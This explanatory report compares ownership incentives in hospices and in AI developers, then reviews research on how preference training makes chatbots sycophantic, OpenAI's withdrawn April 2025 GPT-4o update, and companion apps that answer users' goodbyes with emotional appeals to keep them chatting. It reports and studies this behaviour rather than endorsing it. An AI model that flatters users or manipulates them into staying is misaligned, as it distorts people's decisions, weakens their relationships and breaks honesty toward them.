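Enrolling in a for-profit hospice reduced Medicare's spending on a patient by about $29,000 over the five years after diagnosis, or 36% of the average for all patients in the study. This estimate applies to people who enrolled because a for-profit hospice was nearby. Medicare spent about $7,400 more on their hospice care but much less on nursing homes, hospital stays, home nursing and drugs. They also had fewer operations and pressure ulcers.

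But the share of these patients who died within five years of diagnosis rose by about 9 percentage points, from an average of 67%. Gruber and colleagues point out that hospice patients agree to give up treatment that might prolong their lives, so an earlier death may be consistent with what they wanted.

Most of these effects come from receiving hospice care at all, rather than from choosing a for-profit over a nonprofit. The researchers estimated that 58% of the patients who enrolled because a for-profit was nearby would otherwise have had no hospice care. The other 42% would have gone to a nonprofit, and the effect of ownership can be measured only among them.

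| Effect of a for-profit hospice | On patients who would have had no hospice | On patients who would have used a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending over five years | down $44,000 | down $8,000 (not significant) |
| Deaths within five years | up 15 percentage points | no clear change |
| Days in hospice | up 69 | up 52 |

For patients who would otherwise have used a nonprofit hospice, using a for-profit one did not clearly save money and did not increase deaths within five years. Gruber and colleagues conclude that there were no major differences in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospices. In separate data from California, both types made about one visit every two days, although the number varied more among for-profits.

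One of their estimates fits this conclusion less well. Among patients who would otherwise have used a nonprofit, deaths within 90 days of diagnosis rose by 7.7 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 14 points). The difference had disappeared by five years. Some patients may have entered hospice earlier and given up treatment sooner, or the increase may be a chance result among the many outcomes tested. Gruber and colleagues did not use the family surveys, so their study doesn't contradict the finding that families rate nonprofits higher.

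The savings are also open to debate. Patients who would otherwise have had no hospice care lost about seven months of life over the five years, and part of the saving presumably comes from not caring for them during those months. Gruber and colleagues count an earlier death as a harm only if the patient or family did not understand this risk. If a year of life is worth $150,000, the loss for each uninformed patient is about $90,000, against a saving of $44,000 per patient, so enrolment would do more harm than good if more than about half of the patients were uninformed. At $75,000 a year, the savings would exceed the harm unless nearly all patients were uninformed.

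Nobody knows the real share. Patients or their carers sign a form to confirm they understand, but prosecutors in some fraud cases have alleged that families did not know what they were agreeing to. Someone else often decides for people with dementia, so a signature is weak evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether hospice saves money. MedPAC cites a 2015 review by one of its contractors, which concluded that hospice had not reduced Medicare's overall spending and might have raised it because of very long stays. Many older studies look back at what care cost for people who have died, which excludes anyone who left hospice alive. Gruber and colleagues avoid this problem by following everyone from diagnosis, so their estimate deserves more weight for patients with dementia. It is good evidence that the rapid growth of for-profits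 gave more people access to a service that can replace expensive treatment, but nonprofits opening in the same places might have saved as much.

### How much of the longer use is due to payment?

Hospices gain from longer stays because Medicare pays them by the day, but it pays nonprofits and for-profits under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why for-profits' patients stay longer. The best estimate of ownership's effect is the 52 extra days among dementia patients who would otherwise have used a nonprofit. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 19 to 82 days, and it depends on the assumption that people who choose a for-profit because it is close resemble those who avoid a nonprofit because it is far away.

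The payment method seems to determine whether investors prefer longer or shorter stays. Medicare generally pays hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, so an extra day adds costs but no income. After private equity firms bought hospitals, stays became 3.4% shorter. Nursing homes receive a daily rate, and after private equity firms bought them, more patients stayed beyond two weeks.

Hospices also change their behaviour when long stays become less profitable. Gruber and colleagues found that when a hospice was likely to exceed Medicare's cap, its patients were about 24% more likely to be discharged alive and about two percentage points more likely to die within a year. Of the patients discharged alive by hospices very close to the cap, 70% later returned to hospice care, half of them within about four weeks. A separate study cited by MedPAC found that hospices near the cap enrolled more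 new patients towards the end of the year, since each new patient raises the cap.

Fraud lawsuits had a similar effect on long stays. After the government or a whistleblower sued a hospice for enrolling people who were not dying, its stays fell by 6.5 days from an average of 84. Most of these lawsuits targeted for-profits, whose owners stayed the same. But the sued hospices also admitted fewer dementia patients, including some for whom hospice would probably have saved the most money.

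Nonprofit hospices also face this incentive. Their neurological patients stay for 129 days on average, and a tenth stay for more than 380. Duggan's findings on hospitals suggest that nonprofit managers, too, will look for profitable patients when the payment is large enough. Ownership seems to affect how hard a hospice pursues long stays, but payment by the day gives any owner that wants a surplus a reason to pursue them.

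A different payment formula could remove much of that incentive. According to LeadingAge (2026), in June 2026 MedPAC described three possible changes to hospice payments. In the invented example above, Medicare could replace the $180 a day with $2,500 per patient plus $130 a day. The hospice would then make $500 on every patient, whether they stayed for 20 days or 200. It would have no financial reason to prolong a stay, but it could still make more money by enrolling more people or spending less on each one.

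## How training teaches AI models to flatter

Any hospice paid by the day has a reason to keep its patients enrolled. AI developers face a similar problem, whoever owns them. If a developer trains its models on people's approval, the models may learn to flatter, even if nobody there wants them to.

### How preference training works

A developer builds a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on example answers, written by people or other models, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Preference training usually comes next. Raters compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the training makes the model more likely to give similar answers, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*.

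Suppose a user who has never worked in a kitchen writes that he is about to quit his job and put his savings of $40,000 into a food truck. His wife opposes the plan, but he says she is always negative. The model produces two answers. One congratulates him on his courage, predicts that his wife will come round and offers to help him name the truck. The other warns that he could lose everything, suggests that he first work weekends in someone else's truck, and asks what worries his wife. A rater, who will never find out what happened to the savings, picks the first answer because it is warmer.

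People can't rate every answer a model might write, so the developer usually trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer a score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard version, in which the gap between two answers' scores depends on the share of raters who prefer each one. If 60% prefer the warm answer, it scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

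The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers while limiting how far it moves from the original. Shapira and colleagues call the strength of the push towards high scores β. If the warm and the candid answer are the only two possible, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the warm one by 60/40, or 1.5. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the warm answer if it did so 30% or 1% of the time before this training.

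| Strength of training (β) | Starting at 30% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 68% | 5% |
| 8 | 92% | 21% |

Strong training turns a preference shared by 60% of raters into an answer the model gives 92% of the time. A model that already flattered rarely is harder to train into flattery. Shapira and colleagues stress that the training amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create it. In their experiments, scores that favoured agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up tested.

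A developer can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. If 30% of the model's answers are warm, at least one of four answers will be warm 76% of the time.

### How much raters favour agreement

The 60% in this example is invented but close to what raters have done in practice. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In one that Anthropic gathered from paid raters, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. Excluding the remaining pairs, in which both answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. It also won 59% of the time on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers,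 but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

Much of this preference is harmless, because a user who is right deserves agreement. The collections differ more when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. The collections also contain different conversations, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the choice of raters and their instructions affect how much flattery a model learns.

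### Where a profit motive enters

The result in the food-truck example doesn't depend on who owns the developer. A nonprofit that collected the same choices and trained on them to the same extent would end up with the same model.

Ownership can still affect decisions about training, such as whose ratings to collect, how much weight to give those from users, and whether to release the trained model. Both a company's desire for profit and a nonprofit's desire for more users can influence these decisions.

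Models from a nonprofit do flatter. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with public copies from each stage of training. The company Hugging Face made SmolLM3. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, made OLMo 3 and built Tülu 3 on a model from Meta.

In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two opinions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time. In another test, a separate model counts how often replies to people seeking advice validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's assumptions. The table gives the sycophancy scores in per cent.

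| Test and model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Advice: SmolLM3 | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Advice: OLMo 3 | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Advice: Tülu 3 | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

The nonprofit's final models score about as high for flattery as the company's, or higher. This shows that nonprofit ownership doesn't prevent flattery, though three small models aren't enough to show how nonprofits behave in general.

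### Flattery that begins before preference training

The same figures suggest that preference training is blamed too much. In the advice test, most of the increase had happened by the end of training on example answers. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its final stage of training, which rewards answers that a computer can check and doesn't use human approval.

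Example answers may matter more than preference comparisons because the three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern inside the model that they had linked to sycophancy. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all consisted of example answers, and the highest-scoring datasets often contained cheerful words such as "glad". But the answers that raters preferred scored higher than those they rejected, so preference data does lean towards flattery.

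This challenge to the usual explanation has two limitations. The results may not hold for much larger models. Many of the example answers also came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have learned flattery that raters had encouraged in the commercial ones.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been pretrained already moved towards a wrong answer if the question came with someone's claim that it was right, and moved further if that person was a professor. But when the user objected to an answer by saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," these models mostly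 kept it. Every version with later training gave way to this objection more often than the pretrained model it came from.

Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models also often gave in to simulated users, but those users argued harder, with reasons and citations. A developer that wants to prevent flattery therefore has to check its training text and example answers as well as its raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

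In the best-documented case, users' approval helped to make a model worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

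The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an additional reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably added to the problem. It did not say how much each change contributed.

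Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

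None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' doubts were enough to hold back an update that users liked. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

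The training error was the new balance of reward signals. Nobody seems to have intended the result, and it is hard to predict how several changes will combine. But OpenAI chose which evidence to trust when it released the model. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to please users will do well on all of these, so the tests were likely to favour the flattery that training had introduced. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' doubts, which did not depend on users' approval.

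In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, since people can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them. In its second account, OpenAI made a more useful promise, to block a release over the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

The two accounts do not mention revenue, so they can't show whether commercial pressure affected the decision.

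### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

The food-truck example assumes that the warm answer is bad for the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery does harm. They first measured how common it was in 11 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

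Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including lying about having sent documents. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the tests from March to August 2025, according to their 2025 draft of the paper, so the figures do not describe the models of late 2026.

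Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as justified or unjustified.

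People who received the flattering replies were more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, half of those in the flattering groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Neither the friendliness of the reply's tone nor whether participants thought a person had written it made a clear difference.

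Participants still preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

No group in these experiments received a neutral reply, so they compare approval only with disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the benefits of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. Nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

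Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they asked 1,099 people to discuss a conflict with either this chatbot or a flattering one. After one conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at seeing that person's side. This makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of Cheng and colleagues' results, though the two teams measured different things.

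### How human conversation feels afterwards

Ibrahim and colleagues were mainly interested in the effects of using a flattering chatbot repeatedly. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers think the flattering chatbot raised the standard that friends and family had to meet. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was 0.13 points among those who used the flattering one.

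The fall in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. But the study lasted just three weeks, and someone may use an AI companion for much longer. The study's chatbot also kept no memory of past conversations, and a companion that remembers its user could have a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, the models wrongly agreed with the user about 7 percentage points more often.

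Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, often saying it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Many users dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. Some found the constant praise irritating, and one tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, and it supported them all. But people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often looked for affirmation. If that is typical, some of the people most likely to rely on an AI companion may also be the least likely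 to object to its flattery.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Developers have reduced flattery considerably by using a standard other than users' approval. Anthropic analysed conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy in 9% of those where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was higher for two subjects, at 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude was more likely to give in when users criticised its first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail.

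Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* describes Anthropic's remedy. Anthropic invented scenarios about relationships and had the model write two answers to each. Another copy of Claude then graded the answers by how well they matched Anthropic's written description of good behaviour. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, which was trained with this material, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. It also improved on other subjects.

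In this training, the grader still compares answers, but it follows a written standard rather than its own preferences. In the food-truck example, the grader could favour the candid answer even if most users would have preferred the warm one. But the standard has to be well written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy. It wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down.

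OpenAI also made significant advances in reducing sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores, where lower is better, of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

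In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The update was mainly meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, but it too relied on experts, rather than users' ratings, to judge what makes a good reply.

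Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction, which deducts just enough from the score of agreeable answers to stop training from making flattery more common. In the food-truck example, deducting 0.41 from the warm answer's score would keep that answer at 30% but not lower it. The developer would also have to identify cases where the user is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much user approval a less flattering model might lose. Switching from the flattering replies to the disapproving ones would have lowered quality ratings by about 8% to 13% and users' stated intention to return by about 12%. The experiments did not test a real training remedy, and a good candid model should lose less approval because it can question a plan without condemning the person. However, Anderson and colleagues note that real users objected when their assistant was too affirming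 and again when it became cold.

A developer that wants to reduce flattery must therefore be willing to accept lower ratings and perhaps fewer return visits. It must sometimes hold back a model that users like because a few testers have doubts. Anderson and colleagues would go further and offer users a mode trained on longer-term results, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. But it is hard to tell which of a model's many answers contributed to such results.

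## How revenue makes time spent a target

A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some return visits. How much this costs the developer depends on where its money comes from, because an extra hour of use can bring in revenue or only add to the computing bill.

### What an extra hour is worth

A chatbot's owner pays for computing every time the chatbot answers. Adverts can cover this cost, and people who stay longer see more of them, so an extra hour of use is profitable if the adverts earn more than the answers cost. OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. People on the free plan could turn the adverts off only by accepting fewer messages a day.

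A customer with a flat subscription pays the same for ten hours as for a hundred, so an extra hour adds cost but no revenue unless it makes the customer less likely to cancel. Similarly, hospices paid by the day receive no extra revenue for an additional hour of care that day.

Suppose two customers of a companion app each pay $15 a month, and one uses it for roughly 15 hours a month and the other for roughly 100. These hours are based on figures from Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter. He says in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% spent three to four hours. The other figures in the table are invented.

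| | Average user (15 hours a month) | Heavy user (100 hours a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancelling each month | 20% | 5% |
| Expected length of subscription | 5 months | 20 months |
| Total profit if computing costs 25 cents an hour | $56 | −$200 |
| Total profit if computing costs 5 cents an hour | $71 | $200 |

If computing costs 25 cents an hour, the heavy user pays $15 a month but costs the company $25. The company loses $10 for every month this loyal customer stays, so it would do better to limit heavy use. At 5 cents an hour, the same loyalty makes the heavy user worth almost three times as much as the average one. Cheaper computing therefore gives subscription companies more reason to encourage heavy use.

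Heavy users seem to stay longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 had stopped using it. More intensive use at the time of the first survey was associated with almost twice the odds of still using it at the follow-up. Using it mainly for companionship was not associated with continued use after the researchers controlled for intensity of use.

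Some apps also sell extras, such as more messages or longer replies. An extra hour of use then raises revenue only if it makes the user want something they have to pay for. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion site called Seewa AI, told the Bureau that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". His site allows ten free messages a day. It lets people design a character for free, then asks them to pay when they click to create it. If a user hasn't replied for several days, the site automatically sends an email that refers to their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

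Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users and earned about $100 a month, so it is weak evidence of how large companies behave. But it shows that one person can build these features without pressure from investors.

### Growth targets and investors

Investors may cover a company's losses for years if they expect it to become very large. During that time, an extra hour of use doesn't have to earn money if it helps the company show growth. The usual measure of growth is the number of people who use the product each day or week. That number rises when someone comes back the next day but not when they stay an extra hour, so the company has more reason to encourage regular use than long sessions.

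OpenAI is the best-documented case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Four employees said that people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update were more likely to come back daily.

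In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He postponed several projects meant to bring in revenue, including advertising, according to Fortune (2025). He also told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter. OpenAI was therefore willing to delay revenue while it tried to increase use of ChatGPT.

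Early in 2026, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again. The Information reports that they credited two updates that made the chatbot warmer and better at work tasks. The company can't easily tell how much each change contributed. It had still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

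OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but return rates also rose for the version OpenAI withdrew for flattering people.

A nonprofit can sell adverts and subscriptions, but it can't sell shares to people who expect them to rise in value, so pressure from investors depends on ownership more directly than the other two do.

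### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined three sets of real conversations and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

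The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user and exchange four pairs of messages with the app, then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional appeal to keep the user there.

| App | Goodbyes answered with an emotional appeal | Adverts | Paid extras |
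|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. About a third of the appeals only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Excluding those appeals, the first five apps still responded to about a quarter of goodbyes with something stronger, such as a plea not to abandon the chatbot or a description of it grabbing the user's arm.

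Adverts don't explain the pattern. The two apps with the most appeals carried adverts, but so did Chai, which had the fewest of the five. The study also can't show that the companies wanted these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a clingy character may beg people to stay without any instruction from the company.

Flourish, the wellness app that made no appeals, is run by a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit form, so the result isn't evidence about nonprofits. The researchers had predicted the result and credit the app's focus on well-being. But Flourish also had no adverts or paid extras, so it had less to gain from keeping people in a conversation. A single app can't show whether legal form, purpose or revenue made the difference.

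To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a neutral reply or one of five appeals taken from the real apps, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

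| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

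All five appeals made people stay longer, though the largest increase was less than a minute and a half. The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, while the other appeals often made them angry enough to argue. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing their arm.

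De Freitas warned in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) that these tactics could drive users away, damage an app's reputation or lead to lawsuits. The experiment supports him on the crudest appeals. But the promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to leave the app, complain about it or think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of losing customers is therefore unlikely to stop a company from using it. However, participants were reacting to a single message, and someone who hears the same trick every night may feel differently.

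### When better treatment earns more

A company that depends on subscriptions can sometimes earn more by treating its users better. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a chatbot that decides whether to include an advert in each answer to a non-paying user. Both kinds of answer cost the same to compute. An advert earns money immediately, but seeing many of them makes users more likely to leave for good. An answer without adverts earns nothing that day but makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

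The company should show the advert only if it earns more from the advert than it loses in expected future revenue. Suppose an advert earns 1 cent on average, and omitting it raises the user's chance of subscribing by one in 10,000. If a subscriber is worth $200 to the company, omitting the advert is worth 2 cents, so the company should leave it out. At $50 per subscriber, omitting it is worth only half a cent, so the company should show it.

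When users can easily switch to a competitor, a company has more reason to offer answers without adverts. In the researchers' simulations, companies that showed many adverts earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers later. Removing the adverts afterwards did not fully reverse these losses. An experiment in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive adverts reduced people's engagement, which supports one of the model's assumptions.

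In this model, revenue and users' interests align because people stay when the service is good. The model leaves out other things that can keep people from leaving, such as flattery, dependence and appeals to stay when users say goodbye. A company that applied the model would show fewer adverts, but it might still train its chatbot to tell users it misses them.

Ji and colleagues study a company with no competitors that offers several plans, each with its own price, quality and amount of advertising. Adverts make a plan less useful, but a better chatbot makes adverts more valuable, for example because it understands what the user wants to buy. Advertising can therefore fund a useful service for people who would get none if the company relied on subscriptions alone.

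Subscribers who never see an advert can still lose, because adverts on a cheaper plan can let the company charge more for the ad-free one. Suppose a woman thinks the best plan, which has no adverts, is worth $30 a month and a middle plan is worth $18. The middle plan costs $8, so it leaves her $10 better off, and the company can charge her at most $20 for the best plan. If adverts reduce the middle plan's value to $14 and its price stays the same, it leaves her only $6 better off, and the company can charge her up to $24 for the same best plan.

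Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit. A ban would remove the money that pays for the cheapest plans, while unlimited adverts would make those plans much less useful. They measure users' welfare as how much people value the service minus what they pay, so an hour that someone valued at the time but later regretted would count as a benefit.

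### Flattery without a reward for agreement

A company may also gain from flattery when users don't particularly like it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show this with a model in which the company wants only to make its chatbot look reliable. The company advertises how well the chatbot does on, say, mathematics, but users don't know how well it does on the subject they ask about.

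Suppose a woman thinks an old watch is worth $1,000, and a chatbot finds evidence that points to $2,000. The evidence could be wrong, so an honest answer lies somewhere in between. A chatbot as reliable as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 80% and answer $1,800. One that knows less about watches should give its evidence only 50% and answer $1,500, so an answer further from her estimate is a sign of a more reliable chatbot.

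If users never check answers, the company does best by making the weaker chatbot exaggerate until its answers vary as widely as the reliable one's. The spread of honest answers is proportional to the square root of the weight on the evidence. The weaker chatbot would therefore move its answers √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, times as far from what the user believes as an honest answer would be. In this example, it would say about $1,630.

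Checking every answer reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The result changes when people mostly check answers that surprise them. The weaker chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth, so every check hurts its reputation. An answer closer to $1,000 attracts fewer checks, so the company may do best if the chatbot says $1,300. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the best policy always includes some flattery if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones.

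They have not tested the theory on real companies, and it covers agreement about facts rather than praise. In the theory, companies want a good reputation rather than profit as such, so a nonprofit that wanted people to trust its health chatbot would face the same temptation. Few people enjoy checking answers that confirm what they already think, but users could reduce the temptation by doing so.

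### Does the market push towards more flattery?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found little sign that chatbots are becoming more flattering as companies compete. If flattery raises revenue, competition should make them more flattering. The researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 AI models from 17 companies and counted the arguments in each reply for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024.

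Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more flattering, and some to no chatbot. People rated the more flattering version as slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the evidence for this is weak.

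The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's inclinations than against them, but it still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The more flattering version brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart compared with no chatbot. People may have learned useful facts from the chatbot and allowed for its bias.

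These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng, Lee and colleagues, whose participants preferred flattery to disapproval. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already flattered with one that flattered more. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. If so, companies would have a reason to keep flattery near its present level.

The experiment also used short conversations, mostly about money, rules and forecasts. Someone asking whether to buy shares probably cares more about a correct answer than someone asking whether their sister was unfair to them. The 102 models were general-purpose, and the researchers rated only their first replies, so the results are weak evidence about companion apps or what happens after months of conversation.

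### Heavy use and well-being

Encouraging people to spend more time with a chatbot matters most if the extra time harms them. Studies that only compare heavy and light users can't show whether it does, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

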